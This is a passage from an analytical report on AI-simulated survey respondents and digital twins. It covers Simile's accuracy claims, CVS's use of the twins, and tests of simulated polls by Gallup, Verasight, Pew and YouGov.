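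Fine-tuning with interviews and surveys also closed a median of 69.3 percent of the gaps on the eight distortions, compared with 53.5 percent for Claude with the same information. Claude exaggerated the average size of the experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9, while the fine-tuned model's median factor was 1.0, which means no exaggeration. However, the fine-tuned model had trained on other participants' answers in the same five experiments. Even so, it doubled one effect and missed another.

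The version with only demographics shows how misleading this median can be. Three of the four clear effects disappeared in that version, so its median was 0, and by the formula it closed 86 percent of the gap. A model that always predicted no effect would get the same score.

In the money games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. It sent 90 percent of the money to the partner, where participants sent 68 percent, and put 90 percent into the common pot, where they put 74 percent. Claude had been too cautious in both games, so training overcorrected. The model's average error was still lower than Claude's, at 0.24 compared with 0.29, and close to the 0.21 for participants who played twice. This is probably because guessing the median for everyone keeps this kind of error low, even though it ignores all differences between people.

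Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between Qwen's predictions of personality and participants' own scores from 0.71 to 0.84, just below Claude's 0.86. However, Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. Their model learned from hundreds of answers to each test question. A Simile customer with a new question would not have those answers, so the smaller gains on SocSci210's unseen studies are a better guide to what training alone can do for that customer.

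### Is there a scaling law?

In AI, a scaling law describes how a model's performance changes predictably with the resources that go into it. Such laws helped persuade companies to spend billions on larger language models, because the companies could estimate the improvement in advance. Park told Latent Space that Simile is seeing an "early glimpse" of a scaling law for simulation, with predictable gains from more computing power and more data about people. One of the hosts replied that they needed to see the curve. Park gave no figures, so listeners could not tell how large the gains were or what Simile had measured.

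He has also said that general models have reached a plateau at simulating people. The two claims are compatible, since training on human data could keep helping after ordinary training no longer does. SimBench only partly supports a plateau. Hu and colleagues found that scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time a model's size doubles. But the published scores for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models suggest a slowdown. They rise from −12.0 at 3 billion parameters to 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion, which is about 10 points per doubling between the first two sizes and about 3 between the last two. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are now old.

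For data about people, SocSci210 provides the closest public test. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 50 percent of the participants in each experiment, and performance leveled off at about 10 percent. They suspect their models were too small to benefit from more data, and expect larger ones to do better. Another possible reason is that the thousandth person in an experiment adds little to what the first few hundred showed. In that case, Simile would gain more from new experiments than from more participants in each one. Park says the archive his team drew on has tens of thousands of studies.

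To establish a scaling law, Simile would have to train models of several sizes, use them to predict how well a larger model will do on experiments outside the training data, and then test that prediction. When the hosts asked how Simile tests its simulations, Park described the 2024 Stanford study. The agents in that study ran on GPT-4o with an interview in the prompt, so their accuracy doesn't show how accurate the models Simile has trained since are.

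## What companies use the simulations for

Most of what outsiders know about Simile's commercial product comes from the company, its investors and its customers. Artificial Societies, a British competitor, said that as of July 2026 it knew of no published validation of the product on customers' projects. Artificial Societies has an interest in saying this, but CVS, the customer that has revealed the most, has published only summary figures.

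### From a population to an answer

A project starts with the group of people a customer wants to simulate. Park told Latent Space that a company selling packaged goods across the US might want the general public, while another customer might want Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits and pays such people, with their consent, and builds agents that simulate them. The customer then gives the software a filter that selects which agents to question, and what Park calls an environment, which can be a survey question, an experiment or two versions of a web page.

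Srikant Narasimhan, who leads customer research at CVS, has described the process in the most detail. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) reports that an AI program interviews people about subjects such as filling prescriptions, and that they also share facts about themselves, including their political affiliation. CVS adds purchased data on spending, media habits and internet use, according to CX Network's *How CVS Health created an always on customer using agentic twins*. Simile's software turns all this into a "decision profile" of how each person responds to different situations.

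The twins also receive the news. Narasimhan told the Becker's Health IT podcast that Democratic twins read Democratic news organizations and Republican twins read Republican ones. This keeps the twins up to date, but it could exaggerate political differences. In the Stanford study, the agents' opinions already followed ideology more closely than the participants' did.

A researcher at CVS then types questions into a chat window. A small study takes 15 to 30 minutes, compared with four to six weeks for a study with people, or eight weeks in another of Narasimhan's examples. The 15 to 30 minutes don't include the time Simile must first spend recruiting and interviewing the people behind the twins. For now, only Narasimhan's researchers may question the twins, because a leading question can produce a misleading answer, as it can with people.

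### How many twins CVS has

Reports differ on whether CVS has about 100,000 twins or 400,000. In March 2026, IT Brew reported more than 100,000, built on almost 3 million responses from more than 400,000 people. CX Network also gives around 100,000 and says the rollout began in October 2025. Reports of the July funding round, including Dina's, say CVS questioned 400,000 twins about medication the previous fall. Narasimhan, who runs the program, gives the lower number, so 400,000 is probably the number of people who supplied responses.

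It is less clear who those people are. CVS says the responses cover more than 200 "behavioral scenarios", and the public dataset that Kolluri and colleagues built contains 210 experiments, so the two now match on three figures. But Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews, which the academic experiments did not use.

Narasimhan also told CX Network that CVS uses a second model, which represents the whole US population, to check the individual twins. Perhaps Simile trained that model on the 400,000 participants in the experiments and built the 100,000 twins from interviews. This would fit all the figures, though nobody has confirmed it. Whether the twins came from interviews or experiments matters because the experiment participants gave only about seven answers each, far too few to build a twin like those in the Stanford study.

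### Pills, pets and store layouts

CVS already knew that patients who had better experiences with their pharmacy were more likely to take their medication, but it wanted to know which experiences mattered most. In CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, Narasimhan describes how researchers checked that the twins reproduced known patterns, then gave them a MaxDiff survey, which repeatedly asks respondents to choose the most and least important items from a short list so they can't rate everything as important. The twins ranked trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medication correctly highest, followed by easy refills and pickup.

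The researchers then questioned twins of patients who did not take their medication as prescribed. Many answers were familiar, such as fear of side effects, but patients' worry about starting a drug and then being unable to get a refill was new to Narasimhan's team. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* reports that this worry kept some patients from starting treatment.

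Narasimhan told Becker's Health IT that CVS's operational data supported the finding. This is the closest thing to a check on a result in any of these accounts, but CVS has not published the data. The finding mainly gave CVS more confidence in digital refill tools it was already building, and the accounts contain no report that more patients took their medication afterwards. CVS also does not report putting the same question to a general language model, which might have listed refill problems without any data from patients.

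CVS also used the twins to prepare to sell prescription drugs for pets. Researchers drew four insights from the twins, turned these into six concepts and tested the concepts on the twins in three days instead of two to three months. The twins' responses described giving a pet its medicine as an act of devotion, but an emotional message wasn't enough without assurance that CVS could get the prescription from the vet and understood the side effects. CVS Health credits the chosen concepts with "a higher likelihood of driving prescription fills", but gives no sales figures.

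In another project, CVS combined about 50 of its past studies in the twins to find out which questions were worth new research with real people. This is a sensible use, because a mistake would lead only to a badly chosen study.

Narasimhan writes that simulations have matched known CVS findings at rates of "up to 95%". But CVS had calibrated these agents with its own earlier surveys, customer records and results of A/B tests, which show two versions of something to randomly chosen groups. If the calibration data included the findings later used as the test, the agents were partly reproducing data they had been given. Narasimhan doesn't explain whether CVS kept the calibration and test data separate. He also writes that simulations predicted the direction and relative size of new results before the fieldwork. That would be much better evidence, but he doesn't give the number of predictions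 or how many were wrong.

CVS also uses the twins to compare more options than people could. Narasimhan told CX Network that a person can compare three or four, while the twins can work through 30,000, which helps CVS decide what to change in its stores. Park has mentioned store layouts as one example, according to TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026). CVS can't check a ranking of 30,000 options against people's own rankings, but it could ask people about a random sample of the options, which it hasn't reported doing.

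### Designs, websites and new ideas

Wealthfront, a financial services app, was one of the first customers to want more than answers to questions. Park told Latent Space that Simile's agents can look at images, click through design mockups and use a website for a while before reporting on it. Andrew Crocco, Wealthfront's head of user research, claims on Simile's homepage that Simile expanded the scope of Wealthfront's qualitative research "by 15x without losing depth". He adds that the simulated customers help the team find areas for further research.

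The fifteenfold increase is in the amount of research, and Wealthfront has not reported whether real users had trouble in the same places as the agents. They may not have, since models working from prompts alone reproduced only about 12 percent of shoppers' actions in the study of online shopping sessions. An agent could notice a confusing button without clicking exactly as a customer would, but it might also miss the button that confuses customers most.

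The homepage also carries praise from the telecom company Telstra, the drinks maker Suntory, the Brazilian bank Itaú and a private equity firm. They mention speed, quality and a better understanding of customers, but no measured results. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) lists Deloitte among the companies using the product at scale, but doesn't describe how Deloitte uses it.

Most customers begin with concept testing, which means showing people a product idea or message and asking what they think. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies now test five to ten ideas at most, and that simulation could let them test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 groups.

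The best independent evidence on this use comes from researchers at Adobe. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work, built an agent of each worker, and compared the agents' ratings of new AI product concepts with the workers' own. The agents' ratings were realistically distributed, but the agents failed to reproduce the individual workers they were modeled on. A company could therefore use such agents to estimate roughly how many people like a concept, but the agents may not reliably show which people like it.

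Testing many more ideas also tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose 1,000 ideas are equally good, and the simulation's estimates of their popularity have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring idea will appear about 16 points better than average by chance, compared with about 8 points if there are only ten ideas. Companies that simulate more ideas therefore have a greater need to test the winners on real people.

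### Rehearsing earnings calls

Every quarter, public companies hold a call in which executives present results and answer questions from financial analysts. Park was surprised by how often customers asked Simile to simulate these calls. Simile builds agents of the individual analysts, predicts their questions and simulates how the conversation might go depending on the chief executive's answers.

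On average, Simile predicts eight of the ten questions that analysts ask on an earnings call, according to TBPN Digest's summary of a February 2026 interview with Park. Unlike most of Simile's results, this one compares a forecast with something that happened later. But the figure comes from Simile alone, and the summary leaves out how many questions Simile could guess and how close a guess had to be. Analysts ask about profit margins and next quarter's sales on many calls, so a list of 50 broad questions could easily cover eight of the ten.

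Park argued in the same interview that a general model trained on past calls would make only superficial predictions, though the summary includes no comparison. Simile could test this easily because transcripts of earnings calls are usually public. After each call, it could publish its predictions next to those of a general model that had read the company's earlier transcripts.

### A threshold that allows the wrong answer

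Simile uses total variation distance, the same measure as in SimBench, to judge whether a simulated group is realistic enough. It equals the smallest share of agents who would have to change their answers for the simulated group to match the real one. Park told Sequoia Capital that a distance below 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions". If 57 percent of people prefer a new package and 43 percent prefer the old one, while the agents split 43 to 57, the distance is ½ × (0.14 + 0.14) = 0.14. This is below 0.15, although the simulation gets the majority wrong. The table shows this and two other invented cases, all with distances below 0.15.

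| Question | People | Agents | Distance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer the new package? | 57% yes | 43% yes | 0.14 | The company keeps the less popular package |
| Would you buy this at $20? | 10% yes | 24% yes | 0.14 | The company expects 2.4 times the real demand |
| Do you like message A? | 60% yes | 50% yes | 0.10 | |
| Do you like message B? | 50% yes | 60% yes | 0.10 | The company picks B, the less popular message |

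For a question with two answers, the threshold allows an error of almost 15 percentage points in either direction. When a company compares two messages, the two errors can add up to almost 30 points. A better threshold would depend on the decision. If 57 percent of people favor the new package, the simulation can be off by up to 7 points before it gets the majority wrong.

The measure also ignores the order of the answers. Moving 14 percent of agents from "likely" to "very likely" gives the same distance as moving them from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The Stanford researchers' measure, which counts the steps between answers, would distinguish the two.

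Even two groups of people rarely give exactly the same mix of answers. If five answers are equally common in a population, two random samples of 100 people will differ by about 0.11 on average. With two equally common answers and samples of 1,000, the average difference is about 0.02. A fixed limit of 0.15 is therefore fairly strict for a small survey with many options and very lenient for a large yes-or-no survey.

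Park hopes that Simile can set a standard for simulations, similar to the 0.05 threshold for *p*-values in statistics. That threshold limits how often a test finds an effect that isn't there, but Park did not connect 0.15 to any rate of wrong decisions.

### What "85 to 99 percent accurate" could mean

The Latent Space hosts presented Kapoor's range of 85 to 99 percent as accuracy compared with human focus groups. Narasimhan gives a range of 85 to 95 percent for CVS, measured against traditional research studies. These figures are similar to each other and to the Stanford result of 85 percent, but all three may measure different things.

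Simile has not explained how it calculates accuracy, but it may subtract the total variation distance from 1. With that formula, the bottom of the range, 85 percent, would correspond to Park's threshold of 0.15, and the simulation that chose the wrong package would count as 86 percent accurate. A score of 99 percent would be easy to reach on some questions. For example, if 99 of 100 people want their prescriptions filled correctly, agents that all say yes would score 99 percent.

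A range also matters less to a customer than the accuracy of the answer on the screen. CVS receives a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent with its results. According to CVS Health, the score's inputs include the model's log-probabilities and its performance on past tests. Log-probabilities show how strongly the model favored its answer, but they don't directly show whether people would agree. A model can be very consistent and still miss how much people differ, as Claude did when it gave the same answer for almost everyone.

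Past tests help more, provided the new question resembles the old ones. If the scores are calibrated, about 90 of every 100 results with a score of 90 percent should be correct. Simile or CVS could show whether they are by grouping old predictions by score and publishing the share that were correct in each group. Narasimhan's paper recommends that companies publish regular audits of accuracy and bias, but it includes none of CVS's own program.

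CVS relies heavily on its researchers' judgment. When the twins give a surprising answer, Narasimhan's team investigates it instead of dismissing it. This is a good way to handle surprises, but it won't catch wrong answers that everyone expected. Comparing the twins with Simile's population model may reveal some of these errors, though not any that both models share.

### Why not just run an advertisement?

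Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Park why a company shouldn't run 1,000 advertisements on Facebook and count the clicks, since real data seemed more useful than simulated data. Park replied that a company can reach only Facebook users that way, and that only certain kinds of people respond to online experiments. Simile can run as many tests as a customer wants on a group it has made representative. He added that many customers' main difficulty is reaching the right people, not deciding what to ask them.

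Scale is a good reason to use simulations for early ideas. A live test needs a finished advertisement, costs money each time and shows an unreleased product to the public. In health care it can also affect someone who is trying to get treatment, as Narasimhan pointed out to Becker's Health IT. But a live test measures real behavior, while agents only predict it. Because Facebook can show different advertisements to similar users, an advertiser can learn which one caused more clicks. Clicks aren't purchases, but the advertiser can also track whether the people who click go on to buy.

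Park's point about representative groups is weaker. Simile also has to persuade people to take part, and those willing to be interviewed and share their data may differ from those who refuse. Simile does have one advantage with hard-to-reach groups, because it has to find a patient with a rare condition only once. But it is hard to check the twins, because few such patients are available to answer the new questions themselves. Narrow groups may also be the hardest to predict, judging by Park's own figures for frontier models.

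People on human panels also get tired, and Park said that he would never answer 1,000 survey questions for one company. But panels can reveal something that a company's existing data doesn't contain, such as a complaint that began last week. CVS Health (2026) says that simulations don't replace research involving real people and mainly help it decide what to test in the market. Park told Latent Space that agents can now replace human panels, but then said that Simile is "not replacing human panel".

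The cost is hard to compare because CVS has not disclosed what it pays. A host of the podcast mentioned contracts worth millions of dollars, and Park neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. At that price, a company with three questions a year would do better to ask people, while a company with thousands might save money even after testing the best ideas on a real panel.

### The market and Simile's rivals

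Park puts the market research industry at $100 billion. He thinks this understates Simile's opportunity, because he wants simulations to inform every decision people make about other people. For now, most of the demand comes from companies that already pay for human panels.

Simile has not disclosed its revenue. Bain Capital Ventures reports that Simile has grown fivefold and run "tens of millions of simulations" for companies in the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue. Bain doesn't define a simulation, so it's unclear how much use this represents. If one agent answering one question counts as a simulation, 10,000 agents each answering 1,000 questions would make 10 million.

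Some competitors study real customers instead of simulating them. Encore AI, which has raised $30 million, analyzes recorded sales calls, emails and texts to find out what won or lost a deal, according to ZURB's *Simile is worth $2B for pretend users*. Large platforms can also build their own simulations. The online store provider Shopify is developing SimGym to find changes that would lead more shoppers to buy.

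Artificial Societies simulates how people influence one another and promises answers within 24 hours. It reports that its simulations achieved 86 percent "distribution accuracy" in a January 2026 test against 1,000 real surveys, compared with 91 percent when people repeated the surveys. Both figures are the company's own, but the result for people gives customers a benchmark, which Simile's range of 85 to 99 percent does not provide.

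Aaru is Simile's best-known rival. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, values Aaru at close to $1 billion, about half of Simile's valuation. Simile starts by interviewing individuals, while Aaru quickly builds simulated populations from public and licensed data and focuses on how groups behave. This avoids the cost of interviews but loses the personal detail that improved the Stanford agents. Aaru's customers include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY.

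Aaru reproduced a complex survey for EY in one day, with results close to the original. But it wrongly forecast the 2024 US presidential election, and Huxiu cites the error as proof that reproducing the past is not the same as predicting the future. One close election is a weak test of any forecaster, but Aaru could not have known the result in advance. Few of the commercial results that Simile and its customers have described were checked against outcomes that were still unknown when the simulations were run.

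## Whether simulated respondents can replace opinion polls

A company that can question simulated customers about a new package can also poll simulated voters about the president. Researchers use the term silicon sampling for replacing survey respondents' answers with answers generated by a language model. The method is attractive because surveying people is expensive. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an essay by a machine learning researcher published by AM 920 The Answer, reports that one company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

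### What a random sample provides

The Pew Research Center, an American research organization known for its polls, finds respondents by picking US home addresses at random from a list and writing to the people who live there, and nobody can volunteer. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, explains the procedure in the center's *Q&A* of May 2026.

Because chance decides who gets a letter, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the result of asking everyone. In about 95 of 100 samples, the error stays within this margin:

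margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who give a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. If half of 1,000 people approve of the president, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require a theory of why people approve, and it works equally well for a question nobody has asked before.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the margin for a survey in June. The table also includes Pew's figures for a survey in August and one that began in May.

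| Respondents | Margin from the formula | Margin Pew published |
|---|---|---|
| 3,488 | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 5,166 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 9,750 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

Pew's margins are wider because it weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the group matches the population.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. In all three surveys the cumulative response rate was 3 percent, which accounts for people who never joined the panel or later left it. If those people differ from the respondents in ways that weighting misses, the poll can be wrong by more than its margin, and a larger sample won't correct this.

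Cheaper "opt-in" polls are more vulnerable to fake respondents because anyone can sign up for them. Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI bots could earn $30,000 a month from such polls, compared with $22 from Pew's. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found no single method that reliably solves the problem. Fake respondents particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults, according to Dimock (2026) in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*.

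Simulations have to compete with polls that are themselves imperfect. Simile's rival Aaru points out that pollsters already rely on modeling when they choose a sampling method, decide who is likely to vote and weight the answers. But a pollster's model adjusts answers that people gave. If opinion has shifted for a reason nobody foresaw, some respondents will report the shift, while a language model can only predict it from the information its developers have already given it.

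### Why more agents do not remove the error

If a program questions 1,000 agents, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. That figure measures how much the answer might change if the program drew another 1,000 agents from the same model, but not how far the agents' answers are from the public's.

Adding more agents does not change any error they share. If b is this shared error, the typical total error is √(b² + p(1 − p) ÷ n). The table assumes that half the public says yes and that the agents share an error of 6.7 points.

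| People or agents | Typical error, random sample of people | Typical error, agents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 6.7 points |

When the survey company Verasight raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7 (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). A random sample of about 35 people would have a similar average error on a question that splits the public evenly, if everyone in the sample answered.

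Simile builds each agent from a real person, so interviewing more people makes its agent banks more representative. But more interviews don't correct a bias that all the agents get from the same language model, such as agreeing too readily.

Some pollsters have nevertheless counted agents as people. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a sample of 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. The formula gives a margin of error of 5.1 points for 373 people and 4.4 points for 487, but adding the agents did not make the poll more precise because nobody interviewed any more people.

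### What Simile and Aaru have claimed

Park's contradictory remarks about replacing human panels concerned market research, not opinion polls. The 85 percent figure from the Stanford study measures how well agents match individuals, not how close a simulated national percentage comes to the real one, so it does not show whether simulated respondents can replace polls either.

Aaru has been much bolder about elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a news story about the company carried the headline "No people, no problem: AI chatbots predict elections better than humans". Cameron Fink, one of its founders, predicted that traditional polls would disappear by the next general election.

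On November 2, 2024, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning. Two days later its model had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which Donald Trump won. Fink said afterwards that the results were "within margin of error", which Silver Bulletin calls a meaningless term for a sample of agents.

But 50.5 percent is close to even odds, so Trump's victory barely counts against the forecast. Silver Bulletin's model, which relied on polls, gave Harris a 48.2 percent chance on the same day. The four states count a little more against the forecast, but close states tend to move together, so they aren't four separate mistakes. The episode doesn't support the claim that agents predict elections better than polls, and it isn't strong evidence that they do worse.

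Aaru's results have also reached the public looking like poll results. In March 2026, Axios used Aaru's findings to report that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, in a sentence that didn't mention that the respondents were language models.

### Gallup's test of Simile's method

Gallup, which has polled Americans for 90 years, announced in spring 2026 that it was testing Simile's agents. The work began in fall 2025 with in-depth interviews of about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability-based panel, which it recruits by random selection. As Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, the agents are based on these interviews and on ordinary survey answers. Gallup asks the agents a question and compares their answers with those of real panel members.

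This is a better starting point than a group of volunteers because the people behind the agents came from a random sample, though those who agreed to a long interview may differ from those who refused. But the agents' answers are predictions, so the panel's margin of error does not apply to them.

In the early tests, the agents' answers for the general population were "close enough" to people's for Gallup to continue. This was especially true of questions close to the interview topics. Marlar and Ritter don't give error figures or define "close enough", so the statement is weak evidence of accuracy. Gallup calls its validation independent, but it is also Simile's partner and helps find people to interview.

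Gallup plans the right tests and has promised to publish the results. It wants to measure how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the topics covered in the interviews, and how quickly the agents' predictions go out of date without updates. Those two results would matter most to a customer who wants to use an agent bank for a new topic a year after the interviews. Other tests will cover demographic groups, question formats and the benefit of knowing more about each person.

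For now, Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion or in place of real people in the surveys that track opinion over time. It has also promised never to present simulated answers as human ones.

### Verasight's attempt to build a simulated poll

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations fail. But it has published its questions, a full prompt and the error for each question, which makes its work easier to judge than most claims in this field.

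Morris and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.2 descriptions of 2,000 real respondents and tested it on 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other subjects. The simulated percentages were off by an average of 14.5 points. The answers below come from Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, which compares the real and simulated results.

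| Answer | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| A college degree is "somewhat important" in today's job market | 43% | 100% |
| I unplug from all devices for at least an hour every day | 25% | 0% |
| It was always easy to get the health care I needed | 43% | 0% |
| It was always or usually easy (income under $50,000) | 73% | 0% |
| It was always or usually easy (income over $150,000) | 84% | 96% |

The last two rows show how a stereotype can distort a poll. Richer people did find it easier to get care, but the agents exaggerated the gap from 11 points to 96.

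For the June 2026 study, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous US Census records, which supplied each agent's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. They used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.
3. They gave GPT-5.4 this profile and asked how likely the agent was to choose each possible answer to 16 questions.
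4. They weighted the agents to match the population, as pollsters do with people, and compared the results with Verasight's real surveys.

The error is the average difference between the simulated and real percentages across a question's answer options.

| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Military operation against Iran | 4.6 points |
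| Tariffs | 5.3 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 points |
| Average of all 16 questions | 6.6 points |

The results for the vote and for Trump's approval are about as good as a real poll of 1,000 people. They are also the least useful, since pollsters ask these questions constantly. Party, ideology and past votes explain more than 95 percent of the variation in the answers, so a model given this information has little left to predict.

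Morris and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with recent events and obscure issues. The table only partly supports this. The agents were far off on deportation, one of the best-known issues in the country, but did fairly well on the operation against Iran. Whether opinions follow party lines probably matters more. How much someone has heard about an airstrike depends on what they happened to watch that week, which can't be inferred from their party or income.

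Adding current news reports to the prompt did not solve the problem. Each agent treated the national picture as an instruction for how to answer, and the agents became more alike. CVS also gives its twins the news, so it would be worth testing whether they become more alike too.

The errors were larger within the parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The agents in each party were too evenly divided, and these mistakes partly canceled out in the national total. This may be partly because Verasight predicted the agents' party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. If those models understated how closely the three traits are linked, the simulation would contain too many Republicans who voted for Harris and too many conservative Democrats, which would pull both parties toward the middle.

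Simile's agents should not have this fault, because Simile can ask each person about their party and their vote. Morris and colleagues estimate that the predicted traits account for 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error and the language model for the other 3.0. The split is rough, since they measured the 3.6 on different questions, but it suggests that agents built from interviews could do considerably better. The study is strong evidence against simulated polls built without interviews, but weaker evidence against Simile's. An interview conducted before the strike would still not have helped with Venezuela.

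### The 2026 Senate elections

Most tests of simulated voters concern past elections, whose results may be in the language model's training data. Verasight avoided this problem in the US midterm elections of November 2026 by finalizing its simulated forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote. It used 1,000 agents per state and GPT-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day and with early returns.

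| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were not very accurate either. Keeter (2026) found in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that polls before the midterms got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. With each method's average lean removed, the typical errors would be about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The 14 results are far from independent because the races shared a national mood, so the polls' advantage in accuracy could be smaller or larger in another year.

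This is a respectable result for agents that nobody interviewed. But the simulation depended on polls, since Verasight calibrated the agents to the 2024 results and to Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. If pollsters stopped asking people, the next simulation would have to start from outdated figures. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who did not vote in 2024. These groups have weak ties to a party, and they are often the people whose views a campaign most wants to know.

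### Pew's study of digital twins

On September 30, 2026, Pew published its own experiment testing whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as Verasight's early agents did with the value of a degree.

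In Verasight's June study, by contrast, the differences between the parties were too small. Both findings can be right, because the direction of the error depends on how the agents are built. Asking each agent for its single most likely answer exaggerates the differences between groups, as in the example of the driving charge. Verasight's later program asked for probabilities instead, which allows for disagreement within a group but can overstate it. A pollster therefore can't apply a standard correction to simulated results.

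Pew conducts polls, so it has a stake in the answer, as does nearly everyone who has tested the question. Ben Warner, a co-founder of the British simulation company Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that failures by academics don't prove that a better-funded system would fail. He shared a comparison in which Electric Twin's method did better than the one in a recent academic paper. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that companies need to publish tests of the systems they sell, since outsiders can't show what those systems do by building their own.

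### Adding real people to the simulation

YouGov, an international polling company, sells a product called Parallax that combines quick surveys with digital twins of individual members of its panel. The twins can answer a wide range of questions in seconds. A customer can then put the most important questions to real people, including the panel members whom the twins represent, and get results in as little as 30 minutes. YouGov says that simulated answers alone cannot have a margin of error, and that the surveys supply one.

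Pairing people with their own twins lets a statistician correct for the twins' errors. Suppose YouGov has twins of a very large number of people, and 1,000 of those people also answer the question themselves. A statistician can measure how the 1,000 people's answers differ from their twins' answers and use the difference to correct the result for the whole group. Because the correction uses a sample of real answers, the statistician can also calculate its uncertainty.

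The benefit of adding twins depends on r, the correlation between their answers and people's. At best, 1,000 people with twins are as informative as 1,000 ÷ (1 − r²) people without them. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for their twins, which would make the 1,000 people as informative as 1,042, a gain that would hardly justify the effort. A correlation of 0.70 would raise that to 1,961 and nearly halve the number of interviews a pollster needs. YouGov doesn't say whether it combines the answers in this way or how strongly its twins' answers correlate with people's. Its panel consists of people who signed up, so its margin of error depends more on weighting than Pew's does.

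YouGov says that Parallax cannot replace tracking studies, which ask the same question repeatedly to see how opinion changes. YouGov earns most of its money from such studies, but the technical argument is sound. A simulation that is always wrong by the same amount could still show change, because the error would cancel out. But the error may not stay the same. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that the same prompt gave different results over three months. If a president's simulated approval rating falls five points after a software update, the simulation alone cannot show whether the public or the model has changed.

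Keeping the same model wouldn't be enough either. To update the agents, the developer would have to guess how the news since their interviews had affected each person, and a tracking poll is supposed to replace that guess with a measurement.

### Where simulated answers could help

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, commissioned guidance on AI from a task force co-chaired by Marlar of Gallup. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) write that simulated answers carry "particularly serious" risks when used for anything other than clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work or exploration. They would require researchers to disclose which tasks they used AI for, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the results. Researchers would then have to report 373 human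 respondents for the "boosted" poll and none for a survey made up entirely of agents.

Testing a questionnaire before it goes to real people is the most natural of these uses, because the survey will correct many of the agents' mistakes. If the agents all give the same answer to a question about housing, a researcher can reword it and still ask the public. Agents can also help a pollster choose which 20 of 200 questions are worth the cost of fieldwork.

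Even here, agents may miss the faults a pretest is meant to find. When people don't understand a question or have never thought about the subject, many answer "don't know". Verasight's first agents almost never did, and for the June study the researchers had to tell the model how common such answers usually are. In the test on 52 questions, Verasight also asked questions that allowed several answers, and the agents ignored some options that more than 5 percent of people chose. A pollster who used the agents' answers to shorten the list would have removed options that real people chose.

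Besides pretesting, Gallup's Marlar and Ritter list modeling the answers of hard-to-reach groups as a possible use. These groups are expensive to survey, but the evidence for simulation is worst for them, given Pew's results for Black adults and Verasight's for young people and nonvoters. Nate Silver, who founded Silver Bulletin, argues instead that if AI makes statistical inference cheap, original answers become more valuable. He says a campaign should spend more on reaching a young Black man who voted for Trump, because no model will detect when men like him change their minds.

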